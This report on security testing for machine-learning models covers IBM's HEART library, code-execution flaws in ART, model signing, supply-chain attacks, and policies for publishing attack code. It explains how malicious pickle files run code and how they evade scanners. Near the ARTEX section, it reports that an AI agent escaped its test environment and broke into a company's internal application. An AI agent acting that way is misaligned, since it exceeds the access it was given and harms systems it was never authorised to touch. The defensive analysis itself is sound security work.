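ART has dozens of attacks and defences, which can be too many to choose from for someone who tests systems but doesn't study attacks. IBM made a smaller library for these testers, with money from a US defence programme. According to IBM's PyPI page for the library, *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)*, it offers an "essential subset" of ART's methods and has three modules, for attacks, model wrappers and metrics, but no separate module for defences. The installation file is only 33 kilobytes, which suggests that HEART still relies on ART's code for most of what it does.

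HEART's introduction sorts the methods by three questions that a tester can answer without knowing the names of any attacks: whether someone could carry out the attack in the physical world, what kind of change it makes, and whether the attacker has white-box or black-box access. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a printed patch could hide a vehicle from a drone's camera, and the enemy may have captured a copy of the model. The answers are "yes", "a patch" and "white-box", which leave only a few methods to consider.

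HEART also follows MAITE, a set of shared interfaces for tools that test AI. They specify which functions a model, dataset or metric must have, and what form the functions' inputs and outputs take. ART's wrappers already let any of its attacks run on any suitable model, but only within ART. With MAITE, a tester can prepare a model and dataset once, then use them with HEART for attacks and with another team's tool to check data quality, for example. This saves work only if other toolmakers adopt the same interfaces.

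The guides address several complaints that Mink and colleagues heard. HEART's documentation has tutorials for people new to AI security, step-by-step instructions for people who know what they want to do, and separate explanations of the concepts. IBM also supplies example notebooks, and the library attaches metadata to each assessment for quality control. People who write little code can use a graphical front end made with Gradio, a Python package for building simple web pages around a model.

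Curation saves time and steers people away from weak attacks, provided the curators choose well. It also makes results easier to compare, since testers are more likely to run the same methods. But it also means that everyone misses the same weaknesses. A model can look stronger under HEART than under a wider selection because it faces fewer attacks, and a developer could tune a model against the short list. Because the selection reflects military needs such as drones and surveillance, a bank with tabular data may find nothing suitable.

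A graphical front end lets more people run a test but has a similar weakness, because users can easily accept the default settings without checking that the attack worked. The interface could help by showing warning signs of a failed attack, such as a zero gradient, next to the score.

HEART also depends on ART being maintained. If ART's development has stopped, HEART's maintainers will have to fix faults in ART's code themselves or leave them in place. The security flaw reported in ART up to version 1.20.1 may also affect HEART's users, depending on which functions they call.

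There is little public evidence that anyone uses HEART. The library had reached version 0.4.4 by May 2026. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a page accompanying a talk at the defence testing conference DATAWorks, shows that its makers have promoted it. But IBM's package page lists no users and no faults the library has helped to find. Military testers may be using it on closed networks, where outsiders could not count them.

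### Better measures than stars

GitHub stars don't measure use, and download figures include automatic downloads by build pipelines. A pipeline may fetch ART to attack a model before every release, which is the kind of use maintainers hope for, or only because another package requires it. Download figures don't distinguish between these cases, so subtracting all automatic downloads would also remove real use.

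Maintainers can separate these cases by counting projects instead of downloads. They can search public code for projects that call the library's attack functions, leave out copies, tutorials and coursework, and check which of the rest have done so in the past year. Private projects won't appear, so the count is a minimum. Maintainers can learn about private projects by asking companies directly or letting users choose to report each completed test. Such a report needs only the library's version, the type of model and the type of attack. Including a named product's robust accuracy would help attackers choose targets.

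The number of tests run is still a measure of activity, and it matters less than how many faults the tests reveal and how many of those the developers fix. Suppose 1,000 teams install a tool, 300 run it on a model they intend to release, 120 find an attack success rate above their own limit, and 40 change the model or the application. If 25 of those 40 then pass a new test with an attack adapted to the change, the tool has led to 25 confirmed repairs. These figures also help decide what to improve next. That 700 teams never ran a test suggests a problem with installation or documentation. Better documentation is unlikely to help the 80 teams that found a fault and changed nothing.

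These counts can mislead because a tool with many false alarms will appear to find many faults. A person should check a sample of the reported faults, as with the judges' verdicts in language-model scanners. If the number of faults falls, the models may have improved or the attacks may have become outdated.

Two experiments would give stronger evidence. In one, a company with many teams could add a pipeline check for a randomly chosen half of them, then have outside testers attack the models from both halves six months later. The difference in attack success rate would estimate the check's effect. In the other, researchers could give developers a model whose robust accuracy is already known, randomly assign them to use ART or HEART, and count how many measure that accuracy to within two percentage points in an afternoon. This would show whether curation and a graphical front end help developers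 test a model correctly or only make the test easier to complete.

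## Publishing tools and model files that can be trusted

A team that adds ART to its build pipeline gives it an unreleased model, test data and often the access keys to the storage that holds both. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the tool may get all three. Model files carry a similar risk, because some formats let a file run code on the computer that opens it.

### The flaws in ART

CVE-2026-31228, the ART flaw that NVD published on 12 May 2026, is in the part of the library that connects it to Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines on a cluster of computers. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) and *CVE-2026-31230 Detail* describe two more flaws in the same component. All three affect versions up to 1.20.1 and let an attacker run code on the machine that runs the test.

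| Flaw | What goes wrong | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-31228 | ART runs the text that names the loss function and the training method as if it were code | Those two settings |
| CVE-2026-31229 | ART loads a model file without blocking code inside it | The file, or the setting that tells ART which file to load |
| CVE-2026-31230 | ART runs the text that gives the input's shape and permitted range as if it were code | Those two settings |

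The published severity scores differ. The software company Red Hat rates the first flaw 8.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-31228* (2026), while INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 9.8 in its own *CVE-2026-31228* (2026). The second flaw has the same two scores, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox CVE-2026-31229* (2026) on vuln.today, a site that collects vulnerability records. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31230* rates the third flaw 8.8.

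All the scores come from one standard formula, and they differ because of one input, the access an attacker is assumed to have at the start. The score is 9.8 if the attacker starts with no permissions and 8.8 if the attacker starts with a low level of access. The lower score seems right for a pipeline inside a company, where an attacker first needs a way to change the settings or the stored models. The higher score suits a service that tests files from strangers.

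Most ART users are probably not exposed, since calling the library's attacks from a notebook doesn't normally run the Kubeflow component. A team is at risk if it runs that component and lets other people choose its settings or supply its models. Suppose a pipeline fetches each new model from a folder that several departments share, then tests it with ART. Anyone who can write to the folder can replace a model file with one that contains malicious code, which will run with the pipeline's permissions. A team that tests models from outside suppliers is at greater risk, because an attacker can send it a file directly.

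None of these records lists a fix. Red Hat had listed no fixed version for the first flaw by 22 June 2026, and its *CVE-2026-31229* (2026) listed none for the second by 8 July. The flaws also affect earlier versions, so an older release is no safer. Version 1.20.1 made up 62.8% of ART's downloads over a recent quarter, according to pepy.tech, and older versions made up the rest. A later release may fix the flaws, but users should check its notes for the three CVE numbers rather than rely on a higher version number.

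The repairs look small. ART could read the settings as plain data, pick the loss function from a fixed list and load models with PyTorch's restricted option. Teams that need the component can make these changes in their own copies, and other teams can delete the component. Red Hat advises limiting who can create or change pipelines, which protects the settings, but teams also need to limit who can write to the model storage. Running the test in an isolated container, with no internet access and no keys to other systems, reduces the damage if an attack succeeds.

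vuln.today lists no known attacks and puts the probability of exploitation at about 0.1%. That figure estimates whether attacks will turn up anywhere in the near future. It is not the risk to a particular pipeline that accepts files from strangers.

### Why loading a model can run code

The second flaw comes from pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file holds a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object such as a trained model. One instruction can name a function installed on the computer, and another can call it. Loading a model requires such calls to turn stored numbers back into tensors, the arrays that hold its parameters. But the format doesn't limit calls to that purpose, so a file can also call a function that copies passwords or deletes data.

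The code runs while the model loads. The model may then work perfectly, giving the user no reason to suspect anything.

The safetensors format leaves out executable instructions, so a file cannot specify a function for the loading program to call. The file starts with the length of its header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and the numbers follow. The loading program checks the positions and copies the numbers into memory.

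A safetensors file holds only tensors, so the code that defines the model's layers has to come from somewhere else, usually an established library. Some models on public hubs come with their own Python code, and a user who agrees to run that code loses most of the format's protection. Safetensors also does not protect against a backdoor in the parameters.

Developers who have to open a pickle file can use restricted loading. In PyTorch, the option `weights_only=True` allows the functions needed to rebuild tensors and a few simple containers, and stops with an error if the file uses anything else. PyTorch's tutorial on adversarial examples uses the option, but ART's Kubeflow component leaves it out. PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6, in early 2025, so leaving it out should matter mainly to teams with an older PyTorch. They should check the version inside the container that runs the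 test, which may differ from the one on their own computers.

Restricted loading can fail. Keras, another machine-learning framework, has a similar option called safe mode. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-9905 (GCVE-0-2025-9905)* (2025) records a flaw that let a file run code when Keras loaded it, and links to the patch. According to GCVE's *RHSA-2025:22759*, a copy of a Red Hat security notice, the flaw arose because Keras ignored safe mode for .h5 files, so turning it on did not protect developers who loaded them.

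### What file scanners catch

Static file scanners read a model file's instructions without running them, while dynamic scanners load the file in a monitored environment and watch what it does. Many scanners check what they find against a denylist of functions or actions known to be dangerous.

Python has many functions, and an attacker needs only one that is missing from a scanner's list of dangerous functions. *PickleBall* (2025) shows this with harmless test files. One file wrote to the disk through a less common part of Python's standard library. The static scanner ModelScan passed it because those functions weren't on its list, and the dynamic scanner ModelTracer passed it because it didn't count writing a file as malicious. A second file reached a dangerous function through a module that ModelScan allowed. ModelTracer caught that file, but only after the call had run, so a dynamic scanner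 needs to run on a disposable machine.

*ShadowPickle* (2026) tested a larger group, and its three attacks got malicious files past ten scanners and four model hubs. One attack had an evasion rate of 63% across the scanners. These files were designed to escape detection, so the rate for crude or copied malware is probably much lower. Scanning takes little effort, so it is worth doing to catch that kind of malware. But a clean result is weak evidence that a skilled attacker hasn't tampered with a file, even if a hub displays the result next to the download button.

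An allowlist blocks any function that nobody has approved, so it will sometimes reject a legitimate model with an unusual design. The user notices that error straight away and can investigate, but gets no warning when a denylist misses a malicious file. An allowlist is therefore the better choice for loading unfamiliar models.

### What a publisher should do, in order

The publisher of a tool should start by pinning dependencies, which means listing the exact version and hash of every package the tool needs. The installer then rejects any package whose contents have changed, even if the version number is the same. Pinning also keeps out security fixes, so someone has to review the list regularly. A team that pinned ART 1.20.1 and forgot about it would still have the Kubeflow flaws after a fixed version came out.

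The next step is to make the build reproducible, so that anyone who builds the release from the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. The publisher has to remove things that vary between builds, such as timestamps and the order in which the computer lists files. An outsider can then rebuild the release and compare hashes. A mismatch may mean that someone added code during the build.

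Training a model is much harder to repeat exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. In ordinary double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add in a different order on each run, and the small differences grow over millions of training steps. A model's publisher can instead keep a signed record of how the training ran. SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, has a format for such records in ordinary software. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that the record lists the build system, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the dependencies. A model's record would also include the hashes of the training data.

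The third step is to sign the release. The publisher then adds a statement of contents, usually called a software bill of materials, which lists its components. SPDX and CycloneDX are the common formats, and CycloneDX has a version for models and datasets. When someone reports a flaw in a component, users can search their statements for that component. A match doesn't always mean the software is vulnerable. Red Hat checked four parts of its OpenShift AI platform for the first ART flaw and in August 2026 listed all four as unaffected. Three didn't contain the faulty code, and the fourth contained it but never ran it. Publishing such findings saves customers from repeating the checks.

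Last, the publisher needs a private channel for reporting flaws, with a named person who answers. A private report gives the maintainers time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. In 2025, ecosyste.ms listed a security policy file in ART's repository, yet three flaws became public, and weeks later Red Hat's records still showed no fixed version for two of them. A policy helps little if nobody has time to act on the reports. Maintainers who can't repair a component should remove it from the next release, or at least warn users on the project's front page.

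### Signing a model, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software, has a specification and a free tool for signing models. Take a model with 30 parameter files of 5 GB each, plus a configuration file, a vocabulary file and a template that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. Signing and checking it takes five steps:

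1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each of the 33 files.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into one list. The list takes up a few kilobytes, although the model takes up 150 GB.
3. It signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
4. It records the signature in a public log. People can add entries to the log but can't alter or remove old ones.
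5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature and the log entry, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. It should reject the model if a file has changed, if one is missing or if there is a file that isn't on the list.

Long-lived private keys are a weak point because publishers lose them and attackers steal them. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this problem. The publisher logs in through a provider such as GitHub or Google and receives a short-lived token. A Sigstore service called Fulcio checks the token and issues a one-time certificate that ties the signing key to the publisher's account. A second service, Rekor, keeps the public log.

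The certificate expires within minutes, but the time in the log shows that the publisher signed while it was valid. Publishers can also check the log for signatures under their name that they didn't make, which mean someone else has used their account.

Publishers don't have to use Sigstore. The OpenSSF specification also accepts ordinary keys and certificate chains, which suit organisations that can't put entries in a public log. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), NVIDIA uses the specification to sign all its own models in NGC, its catalogue of AI software. *Sentry* (2025) applies Sigstore-style signatures to datasets as well as models. A signature, like a hash, can't reveal whether data was poisoned before it was signed.

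Hashing the 150 GB model to check it would take two and a half minutes at 1 GB per second, so people running a cluster that starts many copies a day may be tempted to skip the check. A user who has checked a model has to either keep it where nobody can change it or check it again before each load.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or account signed exactly these files. It doesn't prove that the files are safe, that the model is accurate or that its parameters contain no backdoor. The user also has to know which key or account to expect, because an attacker can produce a valid signature for a malicious model with their own.

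A signature covers only the files the publisher includes in it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs the model's parameters but not its templates and configuration files. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the user checks all of it when running the model. The paper adds that this rarely happens on open model hubs, because people treat templates as code that anyone may edit. A publisher should therefore sign the whole release and sign it again after each edit.

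A similar problem arises when someone converts a model. Many users run quantised models, which store each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. Quantising changes the parameter files, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches them. Whoever converted the model can sign the new files, but the user then has to trust that person as well as the original publisher.

A Sigstore signature does not identify the registry that supplied the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the same signed package can sit in two registries with identical signatures. The SLSA record, which covers the build, and the bill of materials, which covers the contents, do not identify the registry either. This matters most to companies with private registries, because an installer that looks for a private package in a public registry may fetch a stranger's package with the same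 name.

### When attackers take over the release process

In December 2024, attackers tampered with the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular library of YOLO object detectors. Two releases on PyPI, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, then installed a cryptocurrency miner on users' computers. The source code on GitHub looked clean because the attackers added the miner during the build. The maintainers withdrew the releases and published a clean one, but within days the attackers used a stolen PyPI access token to publish two more infected versions.

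Comparing the first two releases with an independent rebuild would have exposed them, but checking for a signature from the project's build service would not have, since the real release process produced them. The later two bypassed the build service, so a user who required its signature would have rejected them. Teams that had pinned an earlier version received none of the four.

### The user's checks

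Each of the publisher's steps helps only if users make the matching check.

| Publisher's step | User's check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned dependencies | Install from a list of exact versions and hashes, and try updates on a separate machine first | A package that has changed since the last review |
| Reproducible build | Rebuild the release, or find an independent party who has, and compare hashes | Code that someone added during the build |
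| Signed release | Verify the expected account and every file before loading | A file that someone altered or replaced |
| Statement of contents | Search it whenever a new flaw becomes public | A faulty component inside a larger product |
| Channel for reporting flaws | Subscribe to security notices, and see how quickly the project fixed earlier flaws | A known flaw that nobody is repairing |

Few developers will do all this by hand for every download. Usability studies cited in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* found that whether developers adopt signing depends heavily on how well it fits into their existing work. Publishers should therefore sign automatically in the release pipeline. Installers and model hubs should verify automatically on download and refuse to continue if the check fails, because a warning that users can click past would protect far fewer of them.

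If a model has no signature, a user can still choose the safetensors version if there is one, read any Python code that comes with the model, and record the files' hashes at the first download to detect later changes. If only a pickle file exists, the user can open it with restricted loading on an isolated machine, save the parameters as safetensors, and then use only the new file.

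## Deciding how much attack code to publish

A tool that tests a model has to attack it, so anyone who publishes the tool also publishes working attacks. Strangers can scan a chatbot with the same tool its developer uses. Maintainers have to decide which attacks to release, when, and to whom. The 2018 report that proposed distributing security tools for AI also raised this problem. According to OpenAI, which helped write it, possible solutions included assessing the risks of some research before publication and sharing some security work only with a few trusted organisations.

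### The arguments for openness and restraint

The main argument for open release is that defenders can't measure a weakness without an attack that exploits it. Several defences against adversarial examples looked strong until outside researchers attacked them with better code. Secrecy can also delay repair, because a company has less reason to fix a flaw its customers don't know about. But publicity doesn't guarantee a repair, as the flaws in ART show.

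Supporters of openness add that capable attackers can write their own attacks, so withholding code mainly hurts defenders with fewer resources. This argument came up in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing its largest GPT-2 language models for fear of misuse. Two master's students then built and published their own version, partly to show that the delay was futile. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) answer that publishers should consider all likely attackers, not only the most capable.

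One argument for restraint is that publishing attack code can help those less capable attackers. They may be unable to turn a research paper into working code, but a program with a graphical interface and sensible default settings takes far less skill to use. Publication also does less good if nobody can repair the fault quickly. Retraining a deployed model takes time and may not remove the weakness, and people who have downloaded a copy may never replace it.

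### When publication helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe set out conditions for judging whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge, would soon discover it themselves, or can't apply it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Code and easy-to-use tools extend that zone to less skilled people.

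Defenders gain most if the publication tells them something new and leads more people to work on a solution. An effective solution also has to exist and be cheap to distribute. Ordinary software flaws often meet these last two conditions, because a programmer can write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Flaws in mechanical locks are harder to fix. When a researcher showed in 2003 how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out its master key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building.

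Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. That conclusion doesn't transfer directly to testing tools, because their paper is mostly about people using AI to attack others, as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. No one can patch people's trust in a familiar voice, but the owner of a vulnerable model can at least change it. The conditions are still useful, though they lead to different answers for evasion, poisoning and attacks on language models.

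**Evasion.** Researchers have published the main evasion methods, with free code, for years, so another implementation gives attackers little they don't already have. Some attackers don't even need the code, like those who fooled the phishing detector with simple image edits. Adversarial training gives defenders only a partial remedy, but they can also use attack code to find out that a defence doesn't work, and then keep a human check in place. Publishing general evasion methods therefore probably helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing a ready-made input that fools a named product is riskier, because someone with no skill can use it before the manufacturer has a fix.

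Code is seldom the main obstacle to a poisoning attack, because the attacker also has to get data into a training set and wait for a developer to use it. Defenders who know about the attack can use that time to check their data, which is much easier than repairing a model that already has a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues showed how few poisoned documents a backdoor needs, attackers learned something useful, but defenders probably gained more. Attackers could always have added extra documents to be safe, while developers who believed that larger models needed more poison had little reason to look for such a small number.

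The conditions for publishing attack code are least favourable for language models. A working jailbreak may be text that anyone can copy. A company that hosts its own model can add a filter for every user at once, although a reworded attack may still get through. No one can do this for downloaded copies. Prompt injection is sometimes easier to deal with, because a developer can remove the permission that made the attack harmful.

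It is hard to know how many attackers have already found a given jailbreak. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays researchers up to $15,000 for reporting flaws in generative AI, has rules for splitting the reward when several people report the same flaw. 0DIN evidently expects people to find the same flaw independently, but the rules don't show how often that happens.

The argument that someone else will soon publish the same attack is weaker than it sounds, because every research group could use it to justify publishing first. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow.

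### ARTEX: a testing tool in real intrusions

Attackers have long repurposed conventional testing tools such as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, as Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) points out. The most detailed recent evidence concerns ARTEX, an open-source network-testing program unrelated to the ART library. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the break-in. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026 for authorised tests.

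Attackers were using ARTEX by August, according to an FBI warning reported in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026). The FBI said the program let people with little technical knowledge run complex operations against several targets at once, and that some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. In December, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reported that software built for security testing was being used in real intrusions. Amazon executives said attackers could move quickly and blend in, even when the tools left recognisable traces.

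These reports support the concern about packaging. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, ARTEX's agents run existing security tools, and the program relies on outside language models. It mainly automates work that a skilled person could already do, but skilled attackers used it too. The security company CrowdStrike says that a group linked to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days and did further work inside at least nine of them. The idea of a Goldilocks zone concerns knowledge, so it leaves out the labour that a tool saves for people who already have that knowledge.

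The scale of the misuse is uncertain. The security company Check Point found 1,608 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that another company, Censys, counted 1,465, with about 650 of them in two blocks of identically configured hosting. Some panels may belong to legitimate testers. Censys found other software it classes as a threat on only 155 of the machines, and that class includes other testing tools. One cryptocurrency campaign earned the attacker nothing, although ARTEX's agents exchanged 400,791 messages.

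Defenders have benefited as well. A researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and broke into an internal application at WorkOS, a software company. WorkOS then blocked internet access to its internal tools and began testing its own systems with ARTEX. The reports cover attacks but not the breaches that such testing prevented, so we can't tell from them whether ARTEX has done more harm than good.

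A publisher can't take a tool back after releasing it. Autumn-27 closed the ARTEX project on 8 October, 74 days after its release, but by then people had made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* reports that attackers have since been found using AntiFox, a program built from ARTEX's code, to look for cloud passwords. Closing the project also ended its official maintenance, including for legitimate testers. A publisher who is unsure should therefore start with limited access, which can be widened later.

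ARTEX is only partly comparable to tools for testing models. It can carry out a whole attack, from finding a weakness to copying the data. A library such as ART produces an altered input, but the attacker still has to deliver it and gain something from the model's wrong answer. Language-model scanners are closer to ARTEX, particularly those that pursue a goal over many messages. However, companies can stop many ARTEX attacks by replacing leaked passwords and installing patches, while the owner of a vulnerable model may have no complete fix.

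### Comparing the four options

| Option | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | General methods that are already public, and attacks that no longer work on current models | The publisher can't recall it |
| Release after a delay for repair | A new flaw in a model or application whose owner can fix it | Downloaded copies may stay vulnerable |
| Access for vetted users | Unrepaired flaws that other developers need to test for | Attacks can leak, and small firms may not get access |
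| Release without the strongest attacks | Teaching and first checks | A good result can be misleading |

A delay in publication needs an end date, or an owner can put off the repair indefinitely. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the maker of ordinary software has 90 days to release a patch, and the details become public 30 days after the patch. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days. If the company then gives no good reason for the delay, the programme publishes a limited notice with advice on protection. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets no default deadline for flaws that the company finds in other people's software, on the grounds that complex bugs may take longer to fix.

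Fixed deadlines work less well for models because there may be no adequate fix by day 90 or day 120. A sensible compromise is to publish a limited notice that gives the affected models, the severity and suggested precautions, but leaves out the working attack. Before releasing the attack, the publisher should check that the fix also stops reworded versions of it.

Vetted access lets some defenders test for a flaw before the public learns of it, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of users. Suppose each user has a 1% chance of leaking the attacks within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 18% with 20 users and 87% with 200. Limiting the number of users reduces this risk but excludes many of the small organisations that most need free tools.

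A less obvious drawback of leaving out the strongest attacks is that developers may think their models are safer than they are. If the public attacks succeed 2% of the time and the withheld ones would succeed 20% of the time, a developer who runs only the public tests will badly underestimate the danger. The tool's report should list the number of missing attacks and the kinds of failure they cause. The publisher could also run the withheld attacks on popular models and publish the success rates, which would help developers choose a model without giving anyone the attacks.

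### How 0DIN divided its attacks

0DIN combined these options when it open-sourced its scanner in March 2026. The scanner is free to use and change, and it came with 179 community probes and six from the bug-bounty programme. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* argues that no single team can deal with so many threats, and that keeping the company's tools private would leave the wider internet weaker. The company also sells a managed edition with nearly 500 "pre-disclosure" probes, which test for flaws that are not yet public.

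Attackers could already download 179 of the 185 probes in the release, because these community probes came from the library of garak, the free scanner on which 0DIN built its own. 0DIN made them easier to use, with additions such as a graphical interface and scheduled scans. Only the other six required a new decision about disclosure. Mozilla says that these six had worked on live AI systems before 0DIN "closed the loop", which suggests that 0DIN waited for repairs before publishing them.

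Releasing the 179 openly was therefore a low-risk choice, and publishing the six after a delay was reasonable if the repairs keep working. Withholding the rest is also defensible while they still work on widely used models, but it makes a good result from the free edition weak evidence that a model can resist the newest attacks.

0DIN has also offered hand-picked organisations free access to some unpublished probes. Its invitation describes two levels of access, covering the 150 or the 300 oldest undisclosed flaws. Starting with the oldest makes sense, since the owners of the affected models have had the most time to fix them. 0DIN favours organisations that already use AI, but doesn't explain in the invitation how it would screen out someone who meant to misuse the probes. Running the scans on 0DIN's own service doesn't keep the prompts secret, because a customer can record everything that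 reaches the system under test.

The weakest part of the arrangement is the rule for when details become public. The invitation gives a 120-day timeline, but the 0DIN terms of 2 October 2026 apply that limit only to applications. For flaws in models, 0DIN publishes the details once it decides, "in our sole discretion", that they no longer materially affect mainstream models. This avoids releasing an attack that still works, but 0DIN also sells early access to these flaws, so it has a financial reason to keep them private for longer.

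Judging by the published numbers, many flaws appear to stay private for more than 120 days. The invitation gives a total of 719 documented flaws, and 0DIN says it had spent two years on this work by March 2026. If reports had arrived at a steady rate, about 120 flaws would have been less than 120 days old, yet 0DIN offered invited users as many as 300 undisclosed ones. Reports may have risen steeply in the final months, which would explain part of the gap. 0DIN could settle the question by publishing the number and age of the flaws it withholds, and it could issue a limited notice for any still unrepaired after 120 days.

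## What open-source bodies can do

An open-source foundation is an organisation, usually a non-profit, that hosts software projects for the people who use and improve them. It can settle who controls a library, give it legal help and make it better known. It rarely pays anyone to maintain the code, which is the help most security-testing libraries lack.

### What a foundation supplies

Neutral ownership is the most important thing an open-source body can offer. Microsoft's engineers have little reason to improve a library that IBM could close or redirect at will. If a foundation holds the project's name, website and code repository, no single company can do that. The licence gives some protection, since anyone may copy ART's code and continue it. But a project that changes leaders inside a foundation keeps its name and users, which a copy would have to build from scratch.

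A foundation also expects written rules on matters such as who may approve changes and who settles disputes. The Linux Foundation's site for ART, for example, gives one mailing list for technical governance and another for technical questions.

When ART reached LF AI & Data's "graduate" level, the foundation listed other, more practical services the project had received: programme management, help with events, legal services, and marketing that ranged from building a website to promotion. The list doesn't include salaries for developers. Graduation also made ART eligible for a vote on the foundation's technical advisory council.

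Some foundations now supply security staff as well. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, which has a shared team that responds to security problems and one standard procedure for disclosing flaws. IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA are among the companies taking part. Such a team could help with problems like the three flaws in ART's Kubeflow component. However, Akrites covers "critical" open-source software, and a testing library with fewer than 30,000 downloads a month may not qualify.

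### ART after it left IBM

IBM released ART in 2018 and contributed it in mid-2020 to the Linux Foundation's AI branch, then called LF AI. In its announcement, LF AI (2020) promised to support "neutral open governance". ART graduated in February 2022, according to Owotogbe and colleagues.

People outside IBM took part. The graduation announcement lists contributors and users from Intel, Microsoft, General Motors, MITRE and several universities, but doesn't distinguish those who wrote code from those who only used it. LFX Insights counts contributors from 126 organisations. Microsoft also built a testing tool, Counterfit, on ART and similar libraries.

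It is harder to tell whether the number of contributors has grown. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox One Year Later with v1.4* reports more than 40. Later counts are 343 in December 2021, 131 in March 2025 and 109 in January 2026. A lifetime total can't fall, so these counts must measure different things and don't show a trend.

The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, is more informative. Owotogbe and colleagues list 296 of the requests opened in 2021 as closed, and 60 of those opened in 2024, a fall of 80%. They list no merged requests for ART in any year, which can't be right for a library with so many outside contributors, so their categories are unreliable. But the total across all categories still fell from 340 to 108. Hosting didn't prevent this decline, though there is no evidence that it caused it.

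The evidence is mixed on whether ART depends on one person or company. In March 2025, ecosyste.ms gave it a distribution score of 0.69. This score is normally one minus the busiest contributor's share of all commits, so one person had made about 31% of them, a moderate share for a project's whole history. Control seems to have stayed closer to IBM. When ART graduated, its project leader was Beat Buesser, an IBM researcher, who expected to represent it on the advisory council. On its page about ART, IBM Research still describes its own team as leading development, but it also calls the donation recent, so the wording is probably years old.

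Hosting by the foundation therefore made ART's ownership neutral and probably brought in contributors who would have avoided an IBM product. There is little sign that it made ART's upkeep independent of IBM. Counting the past year's commits by employer would show whether it did, as would checking who employs the three people who can approve changes. The foundation could publish this information for every library it hosts.

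It could also repeat the graduation review. ART graduated because it had "thriving adoption", a flow of contributions from several organisations and documented governance. A project can lose any of these and keep its status. LFX Insights labels ART "Active", with "responsive maintainers" and "regular releases". But it also lists a median response time of 30 days and warns that the pace of development lowers ART's score. A plain notice that the project needs maintainers would be more useful to a developer choosing a library.

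### Four bodies compared by output

Four other bodies work on AI security in the open. OpenSSF, the group behind the model-signing specification, belongs to the Linux Foundation. OWASP is a non-profit best known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a group of companies formed in 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards organisation. NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026.

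| Body | Who pays | What it has released | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF | Member companies and grants | SLSA, a specification and tool for signing models, and guides for developers | Working groups of members' staff and volunteers |
| OWASP's AI projects | Memberships, donations and sponsors | A top-ten list of risks in language-model applications, the AI Exchange guidance, and tools such as Agent Memory Guard | Mostly volunteers |
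| CoSAI | Sponsor companies | Mainly guidance, on subjects such as signing models and responding to AI incidents | Working groups, largely of sponsors' staff |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Members pay for their own tools; its site states no fee | A draft scheme for sharing incidents | Each tool's own maker |

OpenSSF has the strongest record of shared technical work. Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026) reports that SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built, reached graduated status. By May, OpenSSF had also taken in OSS-CRS, a framework for programs that find and repair bugs automatically. In November, Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* announced a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI.

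OWASP and CoSAI mainly produce guidance, which needs less upkeep than code and can reach people who never install a testing library. But guidance can also multiply until developers don't know which document to follow. In April 2026, OWASP, CoSAI, NIST and four other organisations formed MOSAIC to coordinate their advice, as SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes. OpenSSF has since joined. MOSAIC would help developers much more by getting its members to merge or retire overlapping documents than by publishing new ones about how the existing ones relate.

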